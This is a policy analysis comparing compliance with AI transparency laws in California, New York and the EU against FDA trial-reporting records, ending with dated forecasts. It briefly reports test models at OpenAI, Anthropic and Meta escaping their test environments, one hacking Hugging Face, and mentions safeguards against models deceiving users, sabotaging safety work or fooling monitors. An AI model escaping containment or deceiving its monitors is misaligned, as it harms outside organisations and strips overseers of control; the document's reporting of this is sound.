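The filings may still be lawful, because AB 2013 does not define how detailed a high-level summary must be and California had issued no guidance. Goodwin expected other developers to copy the first two or wait for the courts. xAI had already sued the state's Attorney General, arguing among other things that the law forces it to give up trade secrets and so takes its property in violation of the US Constitution.

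By January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had published a training data document for California but none for the EU, although the EU duty was five months older. The amount of detail required explains this better than fear of a fine, since AB 2013 has no penalty of its own and the EU could not yet impose one. A company can easily write a page of general categories for California, while the EU form calls for named datasets and websites.

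### Disclosure before the laws took hold

Developers were not becoming more open on their own. The best measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 items of information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of about 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Training data and computing power were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

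Some of the fall comes from changes in method. The team rewrote the items for 2025 and scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which all scored below average. But six companies that appeared in both editions also lost points: Amazon 2, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Companies that prepared a report for the researchers scored considerably higher than those that left the researchers to find the information themselves. Mistral did not prepare one in 2025, which probably accounts for part of its drop.

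IBM scored highest in the index with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14. Yet IBM has four models on the Dublin list of missing summaries and none on the list of published ones, while xAI and Midjourney have both published summaries. Writer, another of the three highest scorers, has two models on the missing list and no published summary. A company can evidently be open with researchers who ask it for information and still not complete a legal form, so a low score did not reliably predict which companies would leave the form undone.

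Companies had also been inconsistent about publishing safety documents before any law required them to. In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its model card, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. It also found that these frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release. The experts graded the frameworks from B- for Anthropic to D for xAI.

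The same index found no published framework at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Z.ai, another Chinese developer. Outsiders cannot tell whether California's law covers them.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 was against OpenAI, which had published everything on time. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, together with a system card. It was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that the framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving its users or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had released it without them. That would break SB 53's rule that developers must follow their own frameworks.

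Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI reads it as requiring the extra safeguards only when a high cybersecurity risk comes with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company had explained this reading in the system card, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such autonomy in its tests.

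If Midas is right about the wording, public documents show the violation, because OpenAI itself put the model in the high category. If OpenAI is right, whether there was a violation depends on how autonomous the model is. OpenAI concedes that it has no definitive way to measure this and relies on substitute tests and its staff's judgment. Midas replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing long tasks without help, so the company could not rule out autonomy in the new one.

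Midas also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. OpenAI also had to publish a revised framework within 30 days, but only if the passage in the system card changed the rule rather than explaining it.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. A developer in OpenAI's position therefore loses little by waiting, and the public cannot tell whether the state thinks the complaint has merit. Outsiders were similarly uninformed about the FDA's early warning letters until the agency began to publish them.

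OpenAI's answer also shows the weakness of a law that binds companies to rules they write themselves. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the standard very low, since a company may adopt almost any plan as long as it follows it and is honest about it. The complaint depended on OpenAI's framework being specific enough for someone to say the company had broken it.

### The incident that SB 53 did not reach

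In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident. OpenAI made it public anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

OpenAI had not released the two models, so it did not have to publish a transparency report on them. It also did not have to report the loss of control, because the hack did not kill or injure anyone. Pho reports that the state said the incident did not meet the threshold.

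A count of missing documents would show no failure by OpenAI in July, because the company had met its deadlines and none applied to the most serious event of the year.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first large developer to do so. OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also wants stronger security throughout development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

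OpenAI defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This closely matches the Hugging Face hack, but it would exclude a model that escaped its test environment and did nothing to outside organisations. The proposal would still fill a gap, and it has a downside for OpenAI, whose models caused the best-known case. California's legislature does not appear to have taken up the proposal before the 2026 session ended.

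European regulators took up the same events under the AI Act, whose reach is also uncertain. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a report by the broadcaster Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to a model that escapes during testing, but the office has been able to question the companies in the meantime. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the case the first test of the rules.

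### An error that took inside access to find

Dublin's researchers can see that a summary is missing or vague, and Midas could compare two public documents, but neither could have found that a clear document published on time was wrong. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and developers' safety claims, found such a document at Anthropic.

METR reviews developers' own risk assessments. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the topics it examines, including how much AI is speeding up a developer's own research. This is one of the hardest things for an outsider to judge, because the evidence consists of internal experiments and unreleased models. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026 and gave METR access to internal data. In November, METR concluded that the report had understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.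 In a separate assessment that month, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

An understatement like this can be honest. A company may write its report before it has the latest measurements, or choose a cautious method, and Anthropic did let METR check. But someone who read only the August report would have had no reason to doubt it, and such a statement would have counted as correct under the lab's grading rules.

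Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up their own work. Readers of METR's assessment therefore cannot test its estimate. METR also had access only because Anthropic agreed to it, since SB 53 does not require outside evaluation.

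## What the trial record predicts for AI deadlines

The trial record alone suggests three possible forecasts for AI developers. They might miss their deadlines, as most trial sponsors do, or meet them, as the largest sponsors usually do. They might also publish on time but disclose little. More than one forecast could come true, because they partly concern different documents.

### If the penalties stay on paper

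The case for pessimism is that sponsors filed about 40% of due reports on time in both 2019 and 2022, despite a clear rule and a public tracker. The FDA fined no one in that period, as any attentive sponsor could see.

AI developers can learn faster than trial sponsors did whether a deadline will be enforced, because there are few of them and their lawyers follow the same cases. When a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking California's law in early 2026, the Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. In the EU, researchers could find no training summary for 14 of Google's models four months after the Commission gained the power to fine developers, although Google has the staff to write them.

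Regulators can also get used to bad reporting. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study of the reports that device makers send the FDA when their products harm people. These reports are the nearest medical equivalent of the incident reports that California now requires from AI developers. The FDA let some companies send "incomplete, inaccurate, and delayed" information, and the researchers estimated that this led to an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events.

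The 40% is an average across very different sponsors, which weakens this case. No large AI developer resembles a hospital that files one report every few years. But even the largest sponsors missed the deadline for a third of their trials, despite having money, trained staff and decades of experience with the FDA.

### If AI developers behave like the largest sponsors

One reason for optimism is that the AI laws apply mainly to organisations that should find compliance easy. California's law probably covers fewer than 20 large developers, and most of the well-known ones were publishing system cards before any law required it. The biggest could fund a compliance programme like the one at Johns Hopkins with an hour's revenue.

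The timing helps too. A report due at launch resembles trial registration, a deadline that sponsors usually meet.

Drugs already on the market offer another parallel. A company that owes the FDA a further study of such a drug must report on the study's progress every year, within 60 days of the anniversary of the drug's approval. *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* (Eglovitch, 2026) gives the figures for the 2024 fiscal year, separately for ordinary drugs and for biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms).

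| Yearly status reports, fiscal 2024 | Due | On time | Late | Not received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 537 | 430 | 45 | 62 |
| Biologics | 213 | 153 | 21 | 39 |
| Both | 750 | 583 (78%) | 66 (9%) | 101 (13%) |

Companies file postmarket progress reports on time much more often than trial results, 49% of which were on time in the 2022 count, though a progress report is also much less work. The record for progress reports doesn't seem to be improving. CenterWatch's *Nearly One-Quarter of Postmarket Trial Reports Were Late or Not Filed* covers fiscal 2020, and the combined late and missing share was still 22% in 2024.

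A reasonable best case is that AI developers publish 80% or 90% of their documents on time. The figure will probably be higher for flagship models, because journalists look for the system card on launch day. It will be lower where nobody checks, as with British universities on ClinicalTrials.gov and Google's smaller and specialised models.

### If the documents arrive on time and contain little

A developer can meet a deadline with a document that gives readers almost no information. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* attributes this partly to a "specification gap" in the laws between their aims and the disclosures that would achieve them.

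If disclosure is meant to protect copyright, an author needs a way to submit a book and learn whether a developer trained a model on it. California and the EU instead require a description of the training data. A developer could provide an accurate description on time and in the required form without revealing whether it used the book.

Outsiders also cannot easily check the description of the training data by testing the model. A model can memorise a text without reproducing it, so failing to extract it does not prove that the developer did not train on it. The description can also list data that the developer did not use or omit data that it did. Omissions are harder to detect because a researcher has to guess what is missing before testing for it.

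Safety documents have a similar problem. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules on models that developers use for their own research. California requires regular summaries of the risks, and the EU's code of practice asks how developers have used their models, but neither specifies what information to give. The paper proposes specific items, such as how long models work without human steering, what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tried to make a model fool its monitors. Without such a list, a developer can probably comply with a few general paragraphs.

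A trial sponsor has less room to be vague than an AI developer. It must enter numbers in fixed fields, for outcomes it named when it registered the trial. If it registered pain at 12 weeks and reports only sleep quality, a reader can notice. AI developers do not publish a list of tests before they run them. A developer could run 20 safety tests on a new model and publish the 12 that went well, and outsiders would not know about the other eight. A safety framework partly solves this problem if it commits the company to particular tests, but California's law makes such commitments risky.

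Thin documents aren't inevitable, though, since the Dublin researchers gave some small developers high grades. Even a document with gaps can be useful, as OpenAI's system card was to the critics of GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Where the comparison with trials breaks down

**Fewer parties make enforcement much easier.** The FDA has thousands of overdue trials to pursue. If 20 AI developers each released one new or modified model a month, they would owe 240 transparency reports a year, or about one per working day. A single official could check that each report exists. Judging their accuracy would take far more work, so having few developers helps more with missing reports than with thin ones. The drawback is that almost every company the regulator might fine can afford a long court case. xAI has already sued California over the training data law.

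**Developers have more say than trial sponsors do over whether a duty applies.** The trial register shows most of the facts that determine whether the law covers a trial, but in California a developer sets its own test for when an updated model is "substantially modified". Suppose a company releases one flagship model and nine updates in a year and publishes a report only for the flagship. It has published every report it owed if the updates don't count, but only one in ten if they do.

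**No public register lists which AI documents are due.** This makes compliance less likely, mostly for obscure models. The Dublin researchers partly fill this gap for EU summaries, but their count depends on them continuing to search for each document by hand. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drug and Biologics Firms* (2026) explains that federal law requires the agency to publish each year how many studies of approved drugs companies owe and how those studies are progressing. The AI laws don't provide for a similar count of documents due and missing.

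**Rivals can use what a developer discloses.** Drug companies have the same worry, but a delay certificate often lets them wait. The AI laws have no such certificate, so a developer that wants to protect a secret on launch day has to redact it or write less. Some of the pressure that makes trial reports late will therefore probably make AI reports less detailed instead. Charnock and colleagues note, for example, that the amount of computing power a company reserves for internal use might reveal a new training run well before the release, and might push competitors to speed up their own automated research. They suggest giving regulators and auditors the details first and publishing some of them after a short delay. That would restore something like the delay certificate, and it might be worthwhile if the public version included more detail as a result.

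**AI companies release models much faster than sponsors finish trials.** Frequent releases keep a documentation team in practice, which should help. But they also give companies a reason to cover a whole family of models with one document, as Google has done, and they make a late document less likely ever to arrive. Trial sponsors keep filing overdue reports for years, partly because the drugs are still in use, whereas an AI company has little reason to document a model it has already replaced. The gaps in Anthropic's training summaries, for versions 4.1 to 4.6, may never be filled.

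Together, these differences make it more likely that reports on flagship models will be on time but that reports in general will be thin. They also make gaps in reporting on minor models more likely and harder to prove.

### The two shares near 64%

In September 2019, 63.8% of due trials had results on the register. In December 2026, 63% of the AI models on the Dublin lists had a training summary. These figures count different things, so their similarity doesn't show that AI developers comply about as well as trial sponsors did.

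The trial figure covers all studies past their legal deadline, taken from a register of every declared study. The AI figure covers the summaries and models that a few researchers could find, including summaries that are not yet due.

The AI figure also depends heavily on a few companies. If Google published its 14 missing summaries, the share would rise from 63% to 75%. One sponsor's decision is unlikely to have moved the trial figure that far, because that figure covers 4,209 trials run by many organisations. Neither figure measures how many documents came on time.

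### Studies that the FDA orders when it approves a drug

The FDA can do little to a university with an overdue report, but it has a lot of leverage over a company that wants to sell a drug. It often approves a drug on condition that the company studies it further. The law requires some of these studies, for example when the drug has a known serious risk, and companies volunteer others in written promises. If regulators get documents by controlling something companies want, companies should deliver on these studies.

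Two accounts from 2026 seem to disagree about whether companies complete follow-up studies. Al-Faruque describes a paper, published in July, on 370 drugs approved between 2016 and 2023. The FDA had ordered, or companies had promised, a total of 88 trials for 59 of those drugs. Companies had completed 76 of the trials (86%) by the end of 2023 and had published results for 67 of the 76. In September, Hilzenrath (2026) reported in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* that hundreds of such studies were behind schedule.

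Both findings can be right, partly because they cover different studies. The July paper covered 88 trials, or 11 a year. According to Eglovitch, the FDA has set an average of 299 requirements a year since 2018, including laboratory work and studies of older drugs. Of the 316 set in fiscal 2018, companies had completed only 35% six years later, and another 24% were delayed. The July paper evidently covered a small and unusually successful group.

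A study can also be both complete and late. RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation, reported on an earlier group of promised trials. All but one of the finished trials had results on ClinicalTrials.gov, but 82% of those results arrived after the scheduled date. Counting only completion would make these companies look excellent despite their poor record on deadlines.

Counting only unfinished studies makes the record look even worse. Suppose the FDA orders ten studies every January, each due a year later. Nine finish on the due date and the tenth takes ten years, so 90% finish on time. But just after a new batch begins, the open studies are the ten new ones and nine late ones from earlier years, so 9 of 19 (47%) are overdue. The FDA's official figures for fiscal 2024 show that 1,147 of 1,636 open required studies (70%) were on schedule, which the agency emphasised, and the other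 489 were not.

The schedules are open to dispute. According to RAPS, FDA officials say the agency judges a study against its original timetable even when a later delay was justified, which makes some companies look worse than they deserve. Jerry Avorn, a drug researcher at Harvard, told CenterWatch that the original timetables are often too generous. The FDA gave the maker of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm nine years to do its follow-up trial, so the trial could make no progress for years without counting as late.

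The FDA has the most leverage before it approves a drug, but required follow-up studies come after approval. Accelerated approval, for example, lets a company sell a drug on early evidence and confirm the benefit later. One study of 177 of these confirmatory trials, reported by RAPS, found that 54% had missed their due date. The FDA can withdraw approval, but both it and the company know that this would take the drug away from patients who may depend on it. Herder (2019) interviewed FDA leaders for *Pharmaceutical Drugs of Uncertain Value* about the difficulty of enforcing orders for follow-up studies. The paper also notes evidence that these studies often fail to answer the most important clinical questions even when companies do them.

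Tavneos, a drug for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, is a bad case of a delayed study. FDA experts argued against approving it, partly because the safety data were limited. The agency approved it in 2021 and required a safety study of 300 patients to investigate liver damage, among other side effects. By autumn 2025 the company had enrolled 21, according to Hilzenrath. Meanwhile the FDA identified dozens of cases of liver damage possibly or probably linked to the drug. In April 2026 the agency proposed to withdraw its approval.

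The American AI laws give regulators no such hold over safety reports, because developers don't need approval to launch. The EU can restrict a model's access to the market, but only once the model is on sale, which puts it in the FDA's position after approval. By then, thousands of businesses may have built products on the model. New York's ownership statements come closest to a condition on release, but that condition does not cover the safety report, which the public needs far more.

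### Predictions and their test dates

The probabilities below are rough judgments. If Congress overrides the state laws before a test date, predictions that depend on those laws are void.

| Prediction | Probability | Test date |
|---|---|---|
| New York's public list includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI | 75% | 30 June 2027 |
| The Dublin researchers still find no summary for at least a fifth of the models they list, and most of those models belong to companies that have published other summaries | 80% | 1 September 2027 |
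| Fewer than a third of the summaries they have graded earn at least a B for both transparency and usefulness | 85% | 1 September 2027 |
| Those five companies publish a system card or equivalent by launch day for at least nine in ten of the flagship models they release in 2027 | 85% | 31 December 2027 |
| A developer publicly rejects a claim that one of its models or updates needed its own document | 90% | 31 December 2027 |
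| California's first yearly report counts fewer than ten critical safety incidents | 65% | Publication, due in 2027 |
| No regulator announces a fine for a missing, late or thin AI document | 80% | 31 December 2027 |
| At least two thirds of developers that a regulator publicly asks for a specific missing document publish it within 90 days | 75% | 31 December 2028 |

The prediction about New York's list is the earliest test of whether a condition on doing business works better than a fine. If the prediction fails, it will most likely be because the state's new office is slow to publish the list.

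Flagship reports will probably be on time, mainly because of the attention on launch day. For this test, a flagship is any model that its company presents as its most capable at the time. The main evidence against this prediction is the late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing one for GPT-4.1, but no law required either card in 2025. The EU summaries will probably be less punctual, since Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro was at least three months late.

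The forecast about gaps in the EU reflects the current pattern, in which 36 of the 46 missing summaries belong to companies that have published others. Summaries for older models are also due on 2 August 2027, and any that companies don't finish by then will add to the number missing. Companies will probably rush to publish that June and July, as they did before the Commission's fining powers began in August 2026. The researchers also plan to count related models separately, which would raise the missing share.

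Ten of the 64 summaries graded by December 2026 reached a B on both scales. The forecast of thin content would still hold if that share doubled, but it would fail if the AI Office treated vague summaries as breaches and companies rewrote them.

Developers and their critics are already close to a dispute over which models count, including whether OpenAI must provide a separate summary for GPT-5.6 Sol. The updates that California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 could clarify the computing threshold, but not the term "substantially modified".

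California's first incident report will be hard to interpret. A low number of incidents would be weak evidence that the models were safe, since even the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face did not count as one. The prediction is the least certain in the table because the state has not shown how it will count borderline cases.

The forecast about fines is based on the FDA's record, adjusted for the smaller number of companies. The FDA issued its first formal Notice 39 months after the first reports under the Final Rule fell due. At the same pace, California would make its first formal finding in about April 2029. The EU is still drafting its procedure for fines. But the attorneys general of California and New York are elected, and a case against a famous AI company could win votes, so an early fine is more likely than it was for trial sponsors. The forecast excludes New York's fine of $1,000 a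 day for a missing ownership statement, because an official can impose it without judging any content.

The prediction about letters has the strongest evidence from trials but the least from AI. Sponsors that filed after an FDA warning typically did so within about three weeks. The FDA had not yet published those warnings, so a letter about a specific missing document may work even if the public never sees it. The AI Office's letters of August 2026 could have tested this, but the office has not named the recipients. If neither the office nor a state regulator names a company by the end of 2028, the prediction will remain untested.
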